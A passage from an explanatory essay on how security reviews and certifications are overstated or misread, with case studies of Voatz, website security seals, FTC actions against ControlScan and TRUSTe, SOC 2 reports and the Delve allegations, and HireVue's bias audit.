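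ShiftState's review is the clearest example of a review being described as broader than it was. Free Speech For People (2020), a campaign group, quotes a letter to ShiftState complaining that Voatz had refused to provide a copy of the report. The letter's recipient had nevertheless told the press that "Voatz did very well" in what the letter calls a "full security review". ShiftState had not reviewed the app or its code. It had found limited logging, unmanaged servers, and that the app's anti-malware protection was switched off during the West Virginia pilot. Voatz may still have done well by the standards of a young company, but outsiders could not judge that without the report.

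On 13 February 2020, MIT researchers Specter, Koppel and Weitzner released *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, the first public security analysis of the Voatz app. They worked without Voatz's permission or help, taking the Android app apart to see how it communicated and testing it against an imitation server they had built. They concluded that someone who only watched the network could work out a person's vote from the size of the encrypted message, someone who controlled part of the network could block ballots, and someone who controlled the voter's phone could disable the app's protection and change the vote.

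Voatz answered the same day that the analysis was fundamentally flawed. Its first objection was that the researchers had used a version at least 27 releases old. Edwards and colleagues, who were in the middle of their own review, compared that version with the current code and found only two minor changes relevant to security, neither of which substantially affected the MIT claims. Voatz also objected that the researchers' app had never connected to its real servers. This was true, but they had made no claims about registration or about how the real servers processed ballots. They had speculated that someone in control of the server could alter, expose or discard votes, and Edwards and colleagues, who had the server's code, confirmed it. (To alter a vote already cast, the attacker would also need control of the blockchain, but the server stored the credentials for that.)

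Voatz's objections concerned which version the reviewers had examined and how much of the system they could see. These are good questions to ask of any review, including the company's own earlier ones. Voatz also knew more than its reply suggested. Two days before publishing the reply, it had received an initial evaluation from Trail of Bits confirming that the vulnerabilities existed.

Some press coverage treated very different reviews as if they contradicted each other. Biometric Update added in its headline about the MIT paper that the Department of Homeland Security "seems unconcerned". The department's review the previous autumn had been a one-week search for intruders, and a system with no intruders in it can still have security flaws.

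### What Trail of Bits could and could not test

Trail of Bits had far better access than any earlier reviewer, and its report is unusually specific about the limits that remained. Five engineers spent 12 person-weeks between 21 January and 21 February 2020 working with identified versions of the code for the server, both apps and the administrators' website. The code had over 168,000 lines, and each engineer had to read almost 3,000 a day to cover them all.

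The engineers asked for a running copy of the server on 9 January. They received access on 13 February, the second-to-last day then scheduled, and Voatz asked them not to disrupt it because other auditors were sharing it. They therefore relied almost entirely on reading code. Voatz never supplied the source code for the portal used to audit elections. The engineers found that somebody had deleted 883 files from the server's code repository just before Voatz handed it over. Most held data for setting up databases. Some held passwords and similar secrets, which may explain the deletion, but others were documents that would have helped the review. The review did not cover the conduct of past or current elections.

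Even under these conditions, the engineers reported 48 problems, 16 of them high severity. Some would have let one voter pose as another. An administrator of Voatz's servers could have learned how people voted, altered votes and invalidated the audit trail. The engineers found no mixnet in the code, although Voatz's public FAQ described one.

A parallel study, *Voatz Security Assessment Volume II of II* (Edwards and Glas, 2020), examined the design of 20 components and how Voatz ran them. It brought the total to 79 findings, according to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020). When Trail of Bits checked the repairs in late February, Voatz had fully addressed eight of the 48 technical problems and partly addressed six. Trail of Bits expected that more vulnerabilities remained, given the number already found and the access it had lacked.

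Voatz paid for this review together with Tusk Philanthropies, which had covered election costs for towns and counties that piloted the app. Both had reason to want a good result, so the case is a counterexample to the idea that reviewers always please whoever pays them. Even so, the engineers wrote that the code showed "a clear understanding of software engineering principles", which Voatz could have quoted accurately in a brochure.

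In July 2020 Voatz (2020) dismissed the MIT paper as a "point of view". The company wrote that it had run more than 70 elections without a successful breach and blocked every attempt, and that a federally certified laboratory had now completed "comprehensive system testing" of its platform. The laboratory's test was new evidence, although its value depends on what the laboratory examined. The clean record is weaker evidence. Voatz's US government pilots had around 600 voters by the company's own count (MIT Technology Review, 2020), which would have offered an attacker little reward. Trail of Bits had also found that Voatz could not track the commands its administrators issued and did too little continuous monitoring, so the company was poorly placed to know about every attempt. In any case, the MIT researchers had not alleged that anyone had exploited the flaws. As one person interviewed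 by CoinDesk (2020) pointed out, they were looking for flaws that an adversary could use.

### What the scanners behind website seals find

Voatz is a single, particularly well-documented case. Website security seals can be studied more broadly, because thousands of sites display them and researchers can examine those sites from outside. Security companies sell these badges to websites that pass their checks. One seller, SiteLock (2013), assured shoppers that they could "rest easy" on a site with a respected seal, because independent experts had tested the site.

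*Clubbing Seals*, by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten seal providers in 2014 and found that they relied almost entirely on automated scans, usually run daily or weekly, rather than on experts. Only two offered to scan the pages customers see after logging in. Prices ranged from $84 to $2,388 a year.

To measure what the scanners could detect, the researchers built an online shop with 12 planted flaws and bought seals, or took free trials, from eight providers. The best scanner found five flaws, and two found none. Some of the planted flaws were unusual, but half the providers missed a textbook case of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page. Three general-purpose scanners that anyone could buy found five or six flaws each, more than most of the seal providers found.

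All eight seal providers missed the same four of the 12 flaws, so a shop could have displayed all eight seals while a third of its known flaws went undetected. Because the providers shared these blind spots, several seals together are weaker evidence than they appear.

The researchers also compared 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of the same kind and similar popularity, looking for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain. Sealed sites more often protected their cookies from malicious scripts (42% against 30%), but less often used tokens that block forged requests (6% against 12%) or a setting that stops other sites from framing their pages (3.7% against 5.1%). These results give no reason to think that sealed sites were better run overall, though such signs don't prove that a site is secure or insecure.

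Manual testing produced more alarming results on a much smaller sample. The researchers asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. With eight hours per site, they found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at prices they chose. The nine sites volunteered and may not be typical. But the researchers found another flaw by accident when they asked a sealed shop for permission. Their message contained a contraction such as "don't", and the apostrophe caused a database error, a classic sign that a site is vulnerable to SQL injection.

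When a scan finds a problem, shoppers usually don't learn about it. Most providers give the site a few days to fix the problem, then make the seal invisible if it doesn't. To shoppers, the page then looks like that of a site that never bought a seal, but an attacker who records the seals every day can tell the difference. Over two months, the researchers saw seals disappear or reappear on 333 sites, which would have given an attacker a list of sites to try first.

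### Adverse selection

A seal backed by a weak check can be worse than uninformative, because it can be a sign that a site is less trustworthy than sites without one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern at TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of privacy seals.

Edelman checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited sites, signed up with fresh email addresses, downloaded programs, and recorded any resulting spam or spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

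| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew these figures and nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

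The likely cause is what economists call adverse selection, in which one side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and the terms attract the people the other side would most like to avoid. With seals, the website knows how it treats its visitors and the shopper does not. A famous retailer gains little from a badge, but a site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot, and if the certifier barely checks, that site can get the badge as easily as an honest one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site.

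Edelman suggests that shoppers learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. If shoppers learned quickly, the seal would lose its value and sites would stop paying for it. TRUSTe's membership lists are consistent with Edelman's explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the SiteAdvisor measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour because SiteAdvisor had no records from the 1990s.

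The main result also warrants caution. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might also be more likely to buy seals. When Edelman compared only such sites, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an early version of the study. The company wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first.

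TRUSTe and Edelman could both have been right, because they were measuring different things. TRUSTe's website seal concerned privacy disclosures. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to distribute spyware. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share visitors' addresses. A single test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. The site could follow its policy fully and still do what most visitors would expect a seal called TRUSTe to rule out. In its own terms and conditions, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications.

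Stricter checks may help. Edelman also studied the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, which evaluated applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. That is too few to establish that the seal was a good sign, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate linked the seal to less trustworthy sites, though this result was not statistically significant either. The detailed evaluations also caused a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote the first draft, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe, which had looser checks, stayed in business.

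### What US law counts as deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A policy statement it still uses (FTC, 1983) defines deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a matter likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

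The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it creates, so literal truth is not a complete defence. Accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and a routine disclaimer may not correct it either. If reasonable readers could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But a seller is not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

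The commission applied this test to a seller of seals in 2010. ControlScan offered websites five badges, and shoppers could click on one to read what it meant. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) compares these explanations with what the company allegedly did in many cases:

| Seal | What shoppers were led to believe | What ControlScan did, according to the FTC |
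|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the business's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy practices | Accepted sites that had posted a privacy policy, without reviewing their practices |
| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy policy | Gave the seal to sites that had failed to post one |
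| Registered Member | The site was working towards the card industry's security standard | Gave the seal to sites with possible severe flaws and never required repairs |
| Verified Secure | ControlScan had verified the site that day | Scanned the site once a week |

All five seals displayed the current date, which changed automatically every morning. Readers usually use the date to see that a review is old, so the daily change gave them a reason to think the review was new.

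Under its settlement, ControlScan had to tell its customers to take the seals down and could no longer misrepresent what it checked or how often (FTC, 2010). The court suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company could not pay, and its founder gave up $102,000. Neither the company nor its founder admitted breaking the law.

In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had promised to recertify annually every website that carried its seal. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued with the final order in March 2015, alleges that the company skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe had kept roughly the 1,554 members that Edelman counted in 2006, it would have had to do nearly 11,000 reviews over those seven years, so it probably did most of them. A shopper who saw the seal on a website had no way of knowing whether TRUSTe had skipped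 that site's review.

The second charge concerned how TRUSTe's clients described it. TRUSTe had required them to call it an "independent, non-profit organization" in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 and told its clients so, but it kept recertifying sites that used the old description, some of them until 2013. The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for supplying the wording of its clients' false statements.

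The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting the steps or frequency of its reviews and from giving clients misleading model language. The order runs until at least 2035. TRUSTe also paid $200,000, again without admitting the allegations. The ban on misleading model language is the most interesting part for other reviewers, because penetration testers and auditors also write letters for their clients to show others. The order binds only TRUSTe, but it suggests that a reviewer can be at fault for a misleading summary that someone else publishes.

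Both cases were fairly easy for the FTC because the companies had described checks they did not carry out. Larkfield's testers did all the work they were paid for, so a case against "Regularly tested by independent experts" would have to rest on the impression the line creates. Safety claims normally count as important to buyers. But the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by what a reasonable member of that group would understand, and Larkfield could argue that people who buy software for hospitals know that penetration tests are narrow. The FTC might then need evidence, such as a survey, of what those buyers took the line to mean.

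## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

Hospitals and banks usually need more from software companies than a seal or a testers' letter, and in the United States they commonly ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can sign a report. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a startup that helped companies obtain these reports, of faking them for hundreds of clients. Delve denies the accusation.

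### Inside the report

The company being examined writes much of the SOC 2 report itself. Its managers decide which software, servers, staff, procedures and data make up the system that the report covers, and they write the description of it. They also sign a statement that the description is accurate and that their controls meet the criteria. A control is a safeguard that somebody can check, such as a rule that employees lose their access on the day they leave.

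The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability (whether the service stays up), processing integrity (whether it handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality, and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the other four. The criteria set goals, and each company picks its own safeguards to meet them. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" under each criterion, but as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains, a company's controls don't have to address all of them.

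In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, so a company could pass with a rule it adopted the week before. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over an observation period, commonly between three months and a year. For each control, the auditor lists the test and the result. The tests range from asking staff what they do, which is the weakest, to inspecting records or repeating the procedure.

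Auditors usually test samples. Suppose a large company fails to close 5% of departing employees' accounts on time, and the auditor checks 25 departures at random. The auditor has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no failures. If the auditor finds one, they list it in the report as an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion despite several exceptions if they judge that the company met the criteria overall. Otherwise, they can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give one for lack of evidence.

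Subcontractors and customers also run some of the controls. Most software companies rent servers from a cloud provider and may leave the provider's controls out of the examination, which is called a carve-out. The report then lists the controls the company assumes the provider runs. It also lists controls that the customer must run, such as deciding which of its own staff get accounts. The auditor's conclusion depends on the controls in both lists, which the auditor does not test.

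### A clean report on part of a product

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, began with a website where patients view and pay their bills, and later added the AI assistant that answers their questions. It obtains a Type II report with a clean opinion and sends it to a hospital that wants to buy both products. A careful reader of the 74-page report would find the following.

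| Page | What the hospital would find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2, auditor's opinion | "Larkfield Billing Portal", security only, 1 January to 31 March | The auditor gave no opinion on privacy or on whether the bills are right |
| 11, system boundaries | The portal's servers and database | The assistant runs on other servers, outside the examination |
| 19, subcontractors | The cloud provider, carved out | The company that runs the assistant's AI model isn't listed at all |
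| 23, customer's controls | The hospital must close the accounts of staff who leave | If the hospital doesn't, nobody will |
| 47, test results | Two of 25 former Larkfield employees kept their access for over a week | The opinion is clean despite a failure that bears on patient records |
| 71, management's response | Larkfield has since automated the process | The auditor did not check this |

Page 2 gives the name of the system, the category and the dates, but the hospital has to know that "Larkfield Billing Portal" is only half of what it is buying. The hospital can tell from page 11 that the other half isn't covered, but only because it isn't mentioned there, since a system description doesn't have to list every product the company left out.

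If the hospital reads the report in October, it may also receive a bridge letter, in which Larkfield's managers write that nothing important has changed since March. The auditor doesn't check this claim either. Larkfield has been honest throughout, and its report is useful evidence about the portal. The hospital misreads the report if somebody there files it as evidence about the assistant.

### Restricted readers, SOC 3 and "SOC 2 certified"

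The auditor restricts a SOC 2 report to specified parties, typically customers, serious prospects, their auditors and regulators, who often have to sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving it. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), an article in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, says these readers should know enough about the system and its services. Someone who doesn't know that customers must close their own accounts, or what a carve-out is, could easily think the opinion covers more than it does.

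Companies can order a SOC 3 report to show the public. It uses the same criteria as a SOC 2 report and includes an auditor's opinion, but it leaves out the detailed tests and results. Larkfield could post one on its website, where visitors would see the clean opinion but not the two late account closures.

"SOC 2 certified" is wrong because a SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. Companies often advertise SOC 2 alongside ISO 27001, an international security standard that does have a certification and that many of the same buyers ask for. Even "SOC 2 compliant" is doubtful, since SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", according to the Journal of Accountancy. The journal's *SOC engagements* (2026) reports that the AICPA's ethics staff also consider it a misstatement of credentials to call an auditor "AICPA-approved".

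Calling a company "SOC 2 certified" suggests that it met a fixed list of requirements, but a SOC 2 opinion covers controls the company chose, within a scope the company set. In *SOC 2 Isn't a Software Feature*, Wisnieski objects to software vendors' more basic error of claiming that they can "perform" SOC 2 audits on their own platforms. The audits require an independent CPA firm.

### What buyers ask for

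A hospital might ask Larkfield in a security questionnaire, "Do you have a current SOC 2 Type II report? If so, attach it." Larkfield ticks "yes" and attaches the file. The form has no box for the name of the system or the number of exceptions, so Larkfield completes it without mentioning that the report doesn't cover the assistant.

Sellers treat the report as something one either has or lacks. Nexurion, a vendor, says in *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* that the report moves a security review "from held to approved". Constantin (2026) reports that Scytale, which sells compliance software, sent an LED truck through New York's Tech Week in June 2026 to warn startups that a prospect had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have.

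There is much less evidence on how many buyers read the reports, and most of it comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Chio (2026), who runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors, writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that once a vendor hands over a report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, states that almost no one reads past the cover page but gives no data.

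Some buyers do read the reports closely. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) describes how one accounting firm assesses the reports it receives. The firm looks up the peer-review history of auditors it doesn't know and checks for signs that they relied on a template. It also warns that "Perfect reports can raise concern", because most organisations have a few exceptions. A CPA interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy says buyers sometimes reject a report outright, which makes it worthless to the company that paid for it. These sources don't show how common careful reading is.

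### What DeepDelver alleges and Delve denies

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar reviews in days. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor, and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation. Delve is a software company, not an accounting firm, so CPA firms signed its clients' SOC 2 reports.

In December 2025, several hundred of Delve's clients received an email claiming that their audit reports had leaked through a public Google spreadsheet and were fraudulent. Some of these clients shared what they knew with each other, and on 19 March 2026 they published their findings under the name DeepDelver.

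In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes one client's experience with the service. Delve asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee went to the penetration test, it would come to only $30 an hour. The client could publish a "trust page" listing its security measures before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test and recovery drills that, according to DeepDelver, never took place. Delve also supplied prewritten board minutes, a risk assessment and security incidents, which the client only had to accept.

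The leaked documents matter more because they concern hundreds of companies. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, summarises the analysis of them. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical boilerplate with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, down to a missing word in one sentence.

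| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditors' conclusions? | Delve, before clients had submitted evidence | Independent, licensed auditors alone issue final reports and opinions |
| Why are the reports so similar? | Nobody tested each company separately | Standard industry templates |
| Was the evidence invented? | Yes, and clients clicked to accept it | Delve supplied templates, not evidence |
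| Who chose the auditors? | Over 99% of recent clients went to two firms, Accorp and Gradient | Clients can choose, and other companies also use the firms in its network |
| How did the documents get out? | Delve left a spreadsheet open to the public | A "malicious actor" became a customer under false pretences and took internal data |

Similar wording proves less than it may seem to. Auditors' opinions follow standard models, and an honest firm could copy a typing error from one report to the next. Even the repeated conclusion may be innocent. WeMoral quotes the faulty sentence as "Because there no security incidents reported". Auditors write something like this when they couldn't test a control because nothing had triggered it, and small companies may well go three months without reporting an incident. If each company had a 1% chance of reporting one, there would be about a 7% chance that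 none of the 259 did, but if each had a 5% chance, that would fall to about one in 590,000.

The timing is harder to explain, because a template can supply the wording of a test before the auditor arrives but not its result. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes the leaked files as drafts, with conclusions and test results filled in before clients had provided a company description or any evidence. If the auditors then did their own tests and corrected the drafts, Delve was guilty of bad practice at most. If they signed the drafts unchanged, the reports were fraudulent. The auditors' working papers would show which happened.

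Delve's main defence, "We have never signed an audit report" (quoted in Infinity Compliance, 2026), doesn't answer DeepDelver's charge that others signed what Delve had written. Delve's website advertised AI agents that "write reports" and validate clients' evidence. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, at first called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said no sensitive data was exposed, according to Infinity Compliance. The later statement that somebody had stolen internal data suggests that at least some of the leaked material was real, but it doesn't establish that the files matched the final reports.

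DeepDelver's account also needs care because it is anonymous and angry, and it attributes intent to named people who have not been tried in court. Development Corporate, a business site, quotes a recording in which Kaushik allegedly asks an employee whether Accorp looks at Delve's platform at all. The recording is unproven, and the question alone would not show whether Accorp does.

### What has happened since

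Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April 2026 and asked its founders to leave the programme. In a video, the founders apologised for the "inconveniences" and promised free new audits and a new network of auditors. Several clients moved to competitors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists the AI startup Lovable among them. Lovable said it was not a Delve customer, but both accounts could be true if it had already left.

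Delve was also sued over a data theft. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 2 April that Mercor, a $10 billion startup that provides training data to AI companies, had confirmed a major breach. The attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Strike Graph's *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain* traces LiteLLM's SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate to Delve. Compliance Hub lists a lawsuit, White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp., that names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's developer as defendants. WeMoral also reports a class action filed on 21 April that names Delve over "sham security audits".

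The breach doesn't show that LiteLLM's report was false. A company whose controls were honestly tested can still be attacked, as Euler was after several audits. To hold Delve responsible, the plaintiffs would presumably have to connect faked testing with the weakness the attackers used. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on the allegations and no state accountancy board has disciplined Accorp or Gradient.

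The AICPA has acted on the wider problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy published its warning about quick SOC reports on 1 February, weeks before DeepDelver's post. In it, Terry O'Brien, an auditor, described firms that issued the same report each time "with a different client logo on it".

The magazine's April guidance warns auditors about deals with software vendors that refer most of the auditor's clients, set the auditor's fees or impose deadlines. It also warns against advertising a "100% pass rate", and holds auditors responsible if a vendor markets their audit services misleadingly. DeepDelver's company says Delve told it that no client had ever failed an audit.

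A second measure concerns peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, they may now compare about five files from different partners. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't tailor them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let an outsider check its completed engagements. AICPA staff also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

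These steps would probably catch the pattern DeepDelver describes if someone reviews the firms in question, but they rely on the profession's own members. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the AICPA also has to police the use of its logo.

### Fraud and misreading

If the allegations are true, Delve's clients showed their customers false statements about tests that nobody carried out. Larkfield's report contains no false statement, and the hospital misled itself by not checking what the report covered. Closer reading would have helped the hospital, but it may not expose a well-made forgery. Prosecuting every fraudulent auditor would not help buyers who assume an honest report on one product covers another.

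The two problems are connected because a buyer who doesn't read reports can't tell a fake one from a genuine one. In the first Larkfield example, a clean review of limited scope lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 24%. A report with conclusions written before any testing leaves the chance at 30%, since sound and flawed companies get the same result. The manager who assumed a nearly perfect review of everything would have estimated the chance at about 2% in both cases.

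That manager's habit also affects what vendors buy. If customers ask only whether a report exists, a company that pays $6,000 and clicks "accept" wins the same contracts as one that pays for six weeks of real testing. DeepDelver admits that their own company knew its ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them, and because Delve's well-known clients reassured it. As with TRUSTe's seals, the companies that most need close scrutiny may choose the weakest check.

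Anyone who opened a single file could have seen some of the alleged defects. According to WeMoral, the leaked reports contained test data that looked like random typing, and one had a product slogan pasted into it. Chio writes that large companies appear to have accepted reports obtained through Delve, and that at least one listed company reportedly advertised its "SOC 2 Type II audited" status in filings with the US securities regulator. If the final reports resembled the leaked ones, few of the people who accepted them can have read them closely.

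Even careful buyers would have found it harder to notice how similar the reports were. Each hospital or bank sees only its own vendors' reports, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and has no reason to compare them, whereas the leak put 494 in one place. Restricting SOC 2 reports to informed readers is a sensible way to prevent misreading, but here it may have kept those readers from comparing their reports with each other's.

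### SOC 2 as a starting point

Defenders of SOC 2 can fairly reply that a buyer learns far more from it than from a seal or a one-page letter. A proper Type II report lists every control, how the auditor tested it and any failures the tests found. Without such a report, each of Larkfield's customers would have to send its own inspectors or take the company's word. The examination can also expose gaps that the company didn't know about.

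Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises buyers who find a report's scope unclear or its testing thin to go back to the vendor with questions before relying on it. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) likewise asks readers to evaluate the scope, the testing and the findings. Both firms are in the accounting business, but the advice is sound. The hospital could replace its yes-or-no question with four others:

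- Does the system description include the product we are buying?
- Which subcontractors did the auditor leave out?
- What exceptions did the auditor find?
- Which controls do we have to run ourselves?

Larkfield would have to answer the first question with "only the billing portal", and the hospital could then ask what evidence Larkfield has about the assistant.

A few random checks can also catch outright fabrication. IANS recommends that companies pick 5–10 security claims at random from their own trust pages and confirm that evidence exists for each. DeepDelver alleges that more than half of the measures on its company's page were never implemented. If half were missing, five random checks would find at least one missing measure about 97% of the time.

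The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft reorganises the criteria to make reports easier to understand, and adds points of focus on AI, including prompt manipulation and model monitoring. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also consulting on what a system description must contain. This second consultation bears more directly on Larkfield's report. If points of focus remain optional, a company could still obtain a clean SOC 2 report on an AI product without an auditor testing how the model responds when a user tries to manipulate it.

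## AI products sold on narrow tests and certificates

A SOC 2 report covers how a company handles data. A buyer who wants to know whether an AI product treats job applicants fairly, or detects a knife in a school bag, needs a review of the AI itself. HireVue, which sells software for scoring applicants, and Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, both arranged such reviews and advertised the results. HireVue's auditor stated the limits of its work, but HireVue left most of them out when it quoted the conclusion. According to US regulators, Evolv had unfavourable results removed from the report.

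### What HireVue's auditor examined

HireVue sells employers software that scores job applicants on recorded interview answers and short games. By January 2021 the company had more than 700 customers and a poor reputation among AI researchers, mainly because it had analysed applicants' faces. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really* (2022) reports that HireVue sought outside evaluations partly to build trust.

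One of the firms it hired was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers work from April and May 2020 on a single use of the software, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored them on eight qualities, such as problem solving and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

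ORCAA wrote that its review of HireVue was "not a comprehensive audit". It did not cover the custom assessments HireVue builds to predict how candidates would do on a measure the client chooses, such as sales. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, so the one it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. ORCAA considered accuracy only as far as it affected fairness. It concluded that the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or standard psychological tests would have given, which doesn't show that high scorers do the job well.

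The audit consisted mostly of conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked these concerns and agreed on a list of remedies. ORCAA also reviewed documents about HireVue's testing, but according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), it did not examine the training data or the code. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not restricted the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

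The main legal standard in the report is the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's pass rate below 80% of the best-performing group's as a sign of possible discrimination. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the assessment meets the rule. ORCAA found that HireVue ensured every assessment met this standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue often lacked the data to run the same test for disability and religion.

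The conversations did reveal a problem that a purely statistical audit of scores might have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little speech to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the software score short answers, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human reviewer. The report does not establish whether those candidates fared better with the software than with a person. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which remedies the company had carried out.

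### How HireVue quoted the conclusion

ORCAA's first finding begins "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Because the report covers one use of the software, "the assessments" most naturally means the ones ORCAA had examined. HireVue's press release announcing the result (HireVue, 2021) replaced "The" with "[HireVue]". A blog post from the same day, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), quoted the finding in a slightly different form. HireVue still uses the finding in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) and its 2026 guide for buyers.

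| Document | What "works as advertised" | What it tells the reader about scope |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAA's report, December 2020 | "The assessments" | One use, possibly unrepresentative, with custom assessments excluded |
| HireVue's press release, January 2021 | "[HireVue] assessments" | Early-career hiring, as "a representative use case" |
| Zuloaga's blog post, January 2021 | "The HireVue assessments" | A "representative pre-built assessment" for early-career hiring |
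| HireVue's statement, 2025 | "[HireVue] assessments" | A "detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms", undated |
| HireVue's buyer guide, 2026 | "Hirevue assessments" | An "AI Technology Audit", undated |

The square brackets in the press release show that someone other than ORCAA supplied the word. By 2026 the brackets are gone, so ORCAA appears to have judged HireVue's assessments in general. Mention of what ORCAA had reviewed disappeared first, followed by the date.

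HireVue's press release called the chosen case representative, even though the auditor had specifically warned that it might not be. The company told The Markup that the release named early-career hiring, which is a fair point. Zuloaga also said, perhaps correctly, that the case overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through.

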